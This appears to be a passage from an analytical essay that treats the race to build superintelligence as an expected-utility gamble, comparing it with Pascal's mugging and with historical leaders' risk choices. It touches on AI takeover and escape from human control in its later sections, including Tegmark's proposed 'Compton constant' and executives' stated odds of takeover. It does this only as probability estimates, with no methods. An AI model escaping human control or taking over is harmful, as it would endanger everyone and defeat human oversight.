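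Unbounded utility is a problem for expected-utility reasoning even without a mugger. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) considers an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. If a computer program can keep finding outcomes of ever higher utility, the agent's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also keep finding outcomes of ever lower utility, it is always undefined. A leader who reasoned like this agent could not use expected utility to compare racing with holding back.

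### How the race differs

| | Bostrom's mugging | The AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reward | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 40%, with a 20% extinction risk and an even chance of beating the rival |
| Size of the reward | Any finite amount the mugger names | Limited on Earth, with no obvious limit once it includes space |
| Who promises it | A man who wants the wallet | Advisers or AI companies, some of whom may gain from a race |
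| Price | One happy day | Everyone's life |

The two cases differ most in the probability of the reward. A leader who accepts Yudkowsky's 95% extinction risk, has an even chance of winning the race if humanity survives, and gives his lead a one-in-ten chance of proving decisive has a 0.25% chance of hegemony. That is still 25 trillion times the chance Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise. At the extinction risks most forecasters estimate, it is inaccurate to call the race a Pascal's mugging.

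The race is a more serious matter than the mugging because it risks everyone's lives, while Pascal would lose only something of his own, and after losing a wallet he could refuse the next stranger. That difference would not deter someone whose utility is unbounded, because a larger offer can make up for a larger loss. If Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day and has 40 happy years ahead of him, or about 14,600 days, the mugger can ask for his life instead and multiply the offer by 14,600.

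How much to believe a promise depends partly on whether the person making it stands to gain. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, observe that a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to want someone's wallet, so the mugger's request for it is evidence against the claim. This inference is weaker for an AI company, because a real superintelligence project would also need to ask for money, chips and permission.

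The company's stake still matters if it would lead the company to make the same promise whether or not the promise was true. Suppose a leader gives a 10% chance to the claim that hegemony would be five times as good as survival. An adviser who profits from a race might make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so his making it should raise the leader's credence only to about 14%. If an adviser with nothing to gain would also make the claim 90% of the time if it were true, but only 10% of the time if it were false, his making it should raise the leader's credence to 50%.

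### An adviser who always has a larger number

Suppose a leader has a critic who estimates p, the risk of extinction, and an adviser who wants a race and estimates h, the value of hegemony. Each time the critic raises the estimate of p, the adviser finds another benefit of hegemony to add to h.

| Critic's p | h must exceed | Adviser's h | What the adviser adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.5 | A richer and safer country |
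| 50% | 2 | 3 | A longer future, because a hegemon could prevent wars and plagues |
| 90% | 10 | 50 | The solar system |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 million | The galaxy |
| 99.9999% | 1 million | 10 billion | Every galaxy within reach |

Racing has the higher expected utility in every row. The adviser's reply at 50% may be honest. He might, for example, have studies of war and disease, finished before the critic spoke, which suggest that humanity would last three times as long under a hegemon. He should have included them at the start, but they would still be reasons to think that hegemony is worth more.

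The argument starts to resemble a mugging when the risk of extinction reaches 90%. The adviser knew about the solar system when he said that h was 3, and he has learnt nothing about it since. He raises h only because 3 no longer justifies the gamble. The chance of survival is still 10%, so this isn't yet a Pascal's mugging in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires a tiny probability. By the last row, the probability is small enough to meet that definition. A leader who objects only once the odds become absurd will already have accepted a 90% risk of extinction, based on a number invented to justify it.

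Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009) describes a game with the same structure. You name a number n, then I name a number m, and I win if m times 1/n is greater than 1. Nobody who understood the game would agree to go first. In the race, the critic's n is 1/(1 − p) and the adviser's m is h, so the adviser can't lose if he speaks last.

The obvious remedy is for the leader to make the adviser commit to a value of h before he hears any estimate of the risk. If the adviser chose 3, the break-even risk would be 67%, and the critic's estimate of 90% would be enough to reject the gamble. The leader can also ask whether the adviser would have claimed the same h if the risk were 1%. But an adviser who expects the question can say "10 billion" at the outset, and then the leader has to decide how far to believe him.

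Yudkowsky's original mugger makes a threat, and an adviser can do the same by describing the rival's rule as ever more horrible. This takes less exaggeration than inflating the promised benefits of hegemony. In the earlier example of a monstrous rival, a 0.1% chance of its rule, valued at −998, justified any extinction risk below 99.9%. If the adviser lowers that value to −999, holding back has an expected value of zero, and racing is better at any risk short of certainty. In the basic model, no finite value placed on hegemony can justify racing at every such risk.

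### Believing less in larger promises

Bostrom's Pascal had a good defence when he said that 20,000 livres were less credible than 100, and Baumann notes that the mugger never objects to it. The leader can apply it to the adviser. Let G be the extra value the adviser claims for hegemony over survival, so that G = h − 1, and suppose the leader's credence in the claim is k/G for some fixed k. If the claim is false, hegemony is worth no more than survival. The effective payoff ratio is then

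1 + (k/G) × G = 1 + k

and G cancels. If he gives even odds to hegemony being twice as good as survival, k is 0.5 and his break-even risk stays at 33%, whether the adviser offers him the solar system or every galaxy within reach.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credence to fall as the number of people at stake rises. Among X people, only a handful can decide the fate of all X. Someone told that they are one of the handful should therefore start with a credence of roughly one in X, before considering any evidence specific to them. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* and prefers it, combined with the complexity penalty, to the other solutions he knows.

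He also describes its drawback. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who initially gave him a one-in-a-googolplex chance of telling the truth would still have to think he was lying, because no experience a human brain could have would be strong enough evidence. A physicist with the same prior would have to reject a well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

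Yudkowsky's partial answer is to weigh evidence in proportion to its strength. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, the expected benefit of paying rises to a billion lives, and it would not rise further if he had promised to save more. A sensible person would also wonder whether the original odds were wrong. Yudkowsky says he still feels nervous about this solution.

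A penalty that grows only as fast as the promise also leaves a loophole. In Hiller and Hasan's version of the dialogue, Pascal adopts a credence that falls as the promised number of happy days rises. The mugger then introduces a boss who has arranged for 2ˣ others to make the same promise of x days, and the expected total again grows without limit. Pascal responds with a steeper curve, and the mugger accuses him of picking whichever curve lets him keep his wallet. A leader who chose k to get the answer he wanted would be open to the same objection, so he should choose k before he hears the adviser.

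*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* raises a different objection to Baumann. It argues that if one mechanism could deliver a reward of any size, credence in the reward should depend on whether the mechanism exists, not on the size of the reward. This objection has some force for the AI race, because a superintelligence able to settle one galaxy could probably settle a million. The leader should therefore not find a million galaxies a million times less credible than one.

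Yudkowsky likewise thinks that evidence can easily establish the size of the reachable universe. He estimates that it could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 100 billion humans have lived so far. A leverage penalty would put the prior chance of being among those early humans at roughly 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he thinks looking around a room on Earth supplies far more.

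The leverage penalty does not refute the claim that humanity may have an enormous future. But a leader cannot learn from living on Earth whether that future depends on his own state's rule. Humanity could have that future with or without hegemony, so the adviser needs evidence for the difference in value between the two. The penalty therefore favours holding back, because it weakens the case for a large h but not the case for a large loss from extinction.

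### Estimates picked for their size

An honest adviser can also produce an inflated estimate of h. Suppose h is really 1.2 and five advisers estimate it independently, each equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The leader listens to whoever makes the strongest case for hegemony. There is a 97% chance that at least one adviser overestimates h, in which case the leader hears 1.7 and his break-even risk rises from 17% to 41%. The largest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

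A leader can correct for the curse by weighing each estimate against what he already believed. Suppose he expects an h of about 1.2, give or take 0.5, and an adviser's typical error is half the size of the estimate. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, an estimate of 2 should move the leader to 1.36. An estimate of 10 should move him only to 1.29, and an estimate of 1,000 should hardly move him at all, because the typical error grows with the estimate. These results depend on how sure he is that h is modest. If he thought vast values were occasionally right, large estimates would move him more.

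Selection also biases estimates of p. People who study extinction for a living are more likely than others to have thought it probable before they entered the field, so a leader who relies on them may hear too high a figure. But a leader who wants to race will be drawn to the development team that promises the lowest risk. If the true risk is 20% and each of ten teams is equally likely to estimate 10% or 30%, the most optimistic team will almost certainly say 10%. The leader will then think he needs an h of 1.11 when he needs 1.25.

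Either side can use this defence when the dispute is about p. It counts more heavily against large values of h, because estimates of p cannot exceed 100%, while estimates of h have no upper limit.

### Promises nobody can check

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* argued that the mugger's number becomes irrelevant once it is too large to confirm or even imagine. He added that anyone who lets such threats dominate his decisions can be manipulated by whoever makes the next one. Another commenter replied that even someone almost certain that the mugger is lying has more than enough doubt left to matter when the stakes are this large.

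The reply is correct within expected utility theory, but the worry about manipulation applies to policies, and a government has to have policies. If a state will race whenever someone promises a large enough benefit, every company, ministry and faction that wants a race has a reason to promise a larger one.

Applied strictly, though, the rule would also exclude the critic's forecast of human extinction, which nobody could check before or after the event. A more workable rule gives weight to the parts of a claim that people can test. Researchers can test whether developers can reliably control current AI systems, and analysts can study whether past leads in technology brought military dominance. No one can test this decade whether a hegemon would settle more galaxies than a world of many states. Under this rule, the adviser keeps his first two rows, a richer country and fewer wars and plagues,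 but loses every benefit that comes from space.

Hiller and Hasan reach a similar result while still doing the calculation. They adapt the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which says that one possible god might reward belief and another might reward doubt. If the mugger might deliver 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal for paying, another stranger might deliver the same for refusing, and Pascal has no reason to think the first is more likely. He overlooks the second possibility only because nobody has mentioned it to him.

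Yudkowsky rejects replies of this kind because such remote possibilities would not balance exactly, and with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny imbalance would decide the choice. His objection is weaker in the AI race, where the numbers are smaller. In the adviser's last row, the state has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving and gaining every galaxy within reach. If the state holds back, humanity surely has a better chance than that of reaching those galaxies anyway.

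The danger of racing has no such counterpart on the other side. Hiller and Hasan do not tell Pascal to ignore the chance that the mugger will knock him out, because stepping back reduces that chance. Holding back likewise makes extinction by one's own AI less likely. Their defence therefore favours holding back when the prize is remote, but it doesn't help when p is 10% and the adviser claims only a modest h. The rule that Tarsney (2018) derives in *Exceeding Expectations* from background uncertainty about the value of the world has the same limit. It says that nobody is required to take a gamble that depends on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff.

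### Whether fear of extinction is a mugging

Critics make the same accusation against people who worry about AI. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls existential risk from AI "still science fiction" and accuses longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, of "Pascalian fanaticism". He jokes that he may be succumbing to Pascal's mugging by writing about the subject. On this view, the person who warns of extinction is the mugger, who names an enormous loss, admits that it is unlikely, and asks for money or a halt to AI development.

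The usual reply is that the probabilities people give are not tiny. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the term requires both very high stakes and very small probabilities, and people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes. Yudkowsky complains of the same misuse and says it makes him regret inventing the term. The median forecast of extinction mentioned earlier was around 5%, and some heads of AI companies have given higher figures for catastrophe.

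The Forum entry also compares work on existential risk to voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, yet few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison addresses the worry that an individual, such as a donor to AI safety research, has only a minute chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. A state deciding whether to race is in a different position, because in the basic model its choice changes the risk of extinction by the full amount p.

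One way to test whether the case for caution resembles Pascal's mugging is to count only people now alive and see whether it still holds. At a 5% risk of extinction, racing would kill an expected 400 million of them, which is a powerful reason to hold back even for someone who gives future generations no weight. If the risk were one in ten billion, the expected loss would be less than one living person. Including Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people would raise the expected loss to 50,000 lives, and someone who demanded a halt on that basis would be relying on a minute chance of a vast loss, much as the mugger does.

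The case for racing can also pass this test when the risk of extinction is low. At a 5% risk it needs an h of only 1.05, which an advocate could defend without mentioning space. At 90% it needs an h of 10, which is very hard to defend without appealing to the settlement of other galaxies or claiming that hegemony would greatly lengthen humanity's future.

The reply to Naudé has a weakness. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5% doesn't regard it as minute, but he could be wrong. He may have little better basis for his figure than Bostrom's Pascal had for the probability he gave when the mugger pressed him for one. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at 0%, can reasonably treat a warning about 500 trillion lives as he would treat the mugger. He and the people who say 5% disagree about how AI systems will behave, and the comparison with Pascal's mugging doesn't show who is right.

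## Risks of catastrophe that leaders have named or accepted

Leaders have sometimes estimated the risk of catastrophe and then gone ahead. If they were maximising expected utility, the break-even formula gives the minimum value they must have placed on success. Accepting an extinction risk p in place of certain survival implies a payoff ratio h above 1/(1 − p), and refusing it implies a ratio below that. For a 20% risk, the threshold is 1.25.

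This inference assumes that the alternative was safe, which it seldom is. If holding back carries an extinction risk q of its own, h need only exceed

(1 − q)/(1 − p)

Leaders who name a figure usually name the total risk of catastrophe, but the h they need depends on how much risk their own choice adds. Someone who accepts a 20% risk when holding back would have left a 15% risk needs an h of about 1.06.

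### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit a leader has stated on the risk of catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a fission explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to set the whole atmosphere burning. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he would rather accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity.

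The highest risk Compton would accept became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck's words, as Inside Science quotes them, support the larger figure.

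At Compton's figure of three in a million, the break-even h is 1.000003, so the gain from having the bomb would be worth three millionths of the loss from extinction, or about 7,000 lives on a planet of some 2.3 billion people. That is an implausibly low value for the weapon, since the war had already killed tens of millions and Compton feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. He may have given great weight to future generations, but more likely he chose the figure because it seemed small enough to ignore, as an engineer might choose a safety standard, rather than by looking for a break-even point.

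His remark about the Nazis doesn't fit the limit either, because taken literally it forbids running any chance of extinction. If Compton would have submitted to certain Nazi rule to avoid a risk of just over three in a million, he must have thought life under the Nazis was only about three millionths less valuable than ordinary survival. Nobody who knew what the Nazis were doing could have believed that. The remark makes more sense as a refusal to weigh extinction against anything else, and he did not act on it. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer pressed on because they worried that German scientists were working on a bomb.

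Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that anyone had ever accepted such a risk. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination. But he had already examined ignition himself in 1942 and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in 1991. Emil Konopinski later showed in detail why it could not happen. Bethe said that Compton had seen neither set of calculations, so the idea was "still spooking in his mind" years after the war. When a radiation physicist revived the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities".

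The physics supports Bethe. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists found that the burning air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. This was a yes-or-no result, so it gave no probability that Compton could compare with his limit.

A calculation can still contain a mistake. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of five megatons and got about three times that because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than the wartime team had spent on whether the atmosphere would ignite, and they knew more about fusion. If there was a 1% chance of a serious error in the wartime work and, given an error, a one-in-1,000 chance that the air would burn, the total risk would be one in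 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

Ord also criticises how the team checked its work. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently and a "red team" could have made the strongest case for stopping. AI Frontiers argues that secrecy would also be a problem for a military project to build superintelligence, because it would prevent the open research needed to make the system controllable. The leader of such a project would get his estimate of p from people who are committed to it and whom nobody outside can correct.

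### Kennedy's odds in the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. In a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, Hellman reports that Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians looking back, and gives an estimate of 100 million deaths.

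If nuclear war replaces extinction in the calculation, those odds imply an h of between 1.5 and 2, which means that getting the missiles out was worth at least half as much as avoiding a nuclear war. Kennedy would have accepted 33 to 50 million expected deaths. Yet the missiles hardly altered the military balance. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* says that Kennedy, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara all agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the threat to the United States. McNamara at first saw them as a domestic political problem.

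Kennedy probably would not have traded tens of millions of lives for a political gain. He gave his estimate of the risk afterwards, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) says it applied to one stage of the Cuban missile crisis. He may have thought the blockade much safer when he ordered it.

Kennedy also had no safe option. Most of his advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Soviet forces in Cuba had nine tactical nuclear missiles for use against an invasion, and their commanders could fire them without further orders from Moscow, though Americans learned this only long after the crisis. The blockade probably carried a lower risk of war than an invasion, and it may have raised the risk by less than his figure suggests, compared with leaving the missiles in place. If leaving them there would have led to a 25% chance of war in some later confrontation, accepting a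 one-in-three risk requires an h of only 1.13.

People close to events disagreed about p even in retrospect. In a passage reproduced in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Daniel Ellsberg puts the danger on the last day at far more than one in a hundred, and more than the one in ten estimated by Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official. Ellsberg's reasons include a Soviet submarine on which one officer overruled two others, and which carried a nuclear torpedo the Americans didn't know about. The same decision by the same president implies an h of 1.01 if p was 1%, 1.11 if it was 10%, and 2 if it was 50%.

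Fidel Castro's decision to accept Soviet missiles in 1962 shows why it can be a mistake to infer leaders' values from the risks they take. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* reports that he believed the United States would attack whatever he did, and that "we would disappear". He therefore thought Cuba had nothing to lose by accepting the missiles. But Washington had not decided to attack, and accepting them made the disaster he feared much more likely.

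If Castro thought Cuba was 95% likely to be destroyed anyway, he needed an h of only 0.075 to accept a one-in-three risk of its destruction. A false belief about his enemy would then explain his choice without any unusual ambition, though an outsider might conclude that he put an enormous value on defying the United States. Likewise, a government that races because it is sure its rival is racing need not be unusually ambitious.

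### Mao on losing half of mankind

At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong said that in the worst case a nuclear war would kill half of mankind, but the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. He added that the population would recover in time.

Mao's argument looks like the expected-utility argument with socialism in place of hegemony, but he described a war that half of humanity would survive. He was disputing the view that nuclear war would kill everyone. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who counts future generations, because counting them makes extinction far worse but makes a disaster from which humanity recovers seem easier to justify. If a leader looks only at the years just after the war, socialism has to make each survivor's life more than twice as good to make up for the deaths of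 half of humanity. If he instead adds up human life over 1,000 years and expects the population to recover steadily over 40 years, the war reduces the total by about 1%, and socialism need be only about 1% better than the divided world.

When Mao spoke of losing half the world, he was telling allies that they need not fear American nuclear weapons, at a time when China had none. He gave no probability and wasn't choosing between war and peace. A leader in that position has reason to sound unafraid whatever he privately thinks, so his remark is better evidence of how he wanted the United States to see him than of what he believed.

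### AI executives who named a risk and kept building

Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) relays press coverage of a paper by Max Tegmark, an AI safety campaigner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students, who want developers to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said his own calculation gave a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is 300,000 times the limit in Buck's account, and accepting that risk would require an h above 10.

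The analogy is imperfect because Bethe could use known physics to compare the energy that fusion releases with the energy that escapes as radiation, but nobody has an equivalent theory of whether an AI will escape control. Two teams could therefore calculate very different Compton constants without either making an arithmetic error.

The heads of the leading companies have given lower figures. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible. Both dislike quoting a single probability of doom. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction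 from AI should be a global priority.

All of them kept building. At a 10% risk, h must be above 1.11 to justify building, which looks like a modest, even reasonable, valuation. But 10% is an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, and no single company can reduce it to zero by closing. Suppose the risk is 10% with a given company in the race and 9.5% without it. Its head then needs an h of only 1.006 to justify staying. If he believes his company is the most careful and the risk would be 11% without it, he needs only 0.99, so he could think winning slightly worse than the world as it is and still carry on.

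Whether a developer's entry raises or lowers the total risk is therefore more informative than the total itself, and experts disagree about how competition affects that risk. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies already do so. A company that joins the race may thus make its rivals more dangerous as well as adding a system of its own. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable, because she sees the worst danger in a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Her argument is mainly about war caused by miscalculation, though, so it gives little reassurance about loss of control.

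An executive may also not believe his own figure the way he believes a sales forecast. Ten per cent is a round number, and naming it can make a company look candid or its product look powerful. An engineer who believed he had a one-in-ten chance of killing his family might act quite differently from one who had only said "10%" on a podcast. We can't tell which figure an executive believes from the fact that he keeps building, since a man who privately believes 1% and one who believes 10% but badly wants the prize would both do so.

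A leader may also count only his own losses, in which case he would accept a 10% risk if wealth, fame and a place in history made his life a ninth better. A commenter on the Prisoner's Dilemma essay writes that fast progress could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The essay's author doubts that government leaders think about this but says that heads of AI companies "very well might". On Bostrom's figures, an executive who cared only about his own lifespan could accept a risk of up to 97%.

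Sam Bankman-Fried, by contrast, said he accepted Cowen's bet because its expected value was higher. The AI executives gave a probability of catastrophe but did not say what would be gained by taking the risk, so their remarks are not expected-utility calculations.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right".

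These executives could call for coordination without having a lower h than they did when they were racing. Suppose two equal companies slow down together, so that each keeps an even chance of winning while the extinction risk falls from 10% to 6%. Both gain, however much they value the prize, as long as they lose little from the delay itself. The call for coordination shows only that its supporters prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, which is true in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt.

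A company's decision to keep or break the agreement would reveal something about h if the company was confident that its rivals were complying and that it could win by cheating. No company has yet faced that choice. Embedded evaluators would make cheating easier to notice, so a company's willingness to let them in is better evidence about h than its general support for a slower pace.

President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press and CBS News. That day he also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, so he did not reject every precaution. He gave no estimate of the risk, and a president who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% could have said the same things as one who put it at 50%, so his statements imply no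 particular h.

The Prisoner's Dilemma essay notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned "loss of control" over AI in a speech, and warns that outsiders can find this hard to interpret. A leader may raise the danger because he fears it, because he wants a rival to slow down, or because his officials put it in the text. Such a statement should slightly lower the US estimate of *a*, the chance that China races whatever America does, if Chinese officials repeat the point in private and accept burdensome inspections.

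### What the public fears and what it would accept

Citizens bear most of the risk, so the limits they would set on it matter at least as much as their leaders'. The essay cites polls that show widespread worry. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday.

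Neither poll asked what chance of extinction people would accept for the benefits of AI, so neither gives a break-even risk. The answers do not even show whether that risk would be high or low. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity might still want it built because she thinks it could cure her child, while someone who thinks the danger is very small might still object to anyone taking that risk on his behalf.

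A survey could ask the question directly by offering the two options in the basic model and raising the risk until the respondent changed her mind. Many people would probably say they would accept no risk at all, although they may only mean that the risk should be too small to worry about. Others might treat 1% and 0.01% as much the same. The survey would also have to say what happens if the country holds back. Someone told that a rival will build superintelligence anyway could reasonably accept a much higher risk than someone offered ten more years of safety research.
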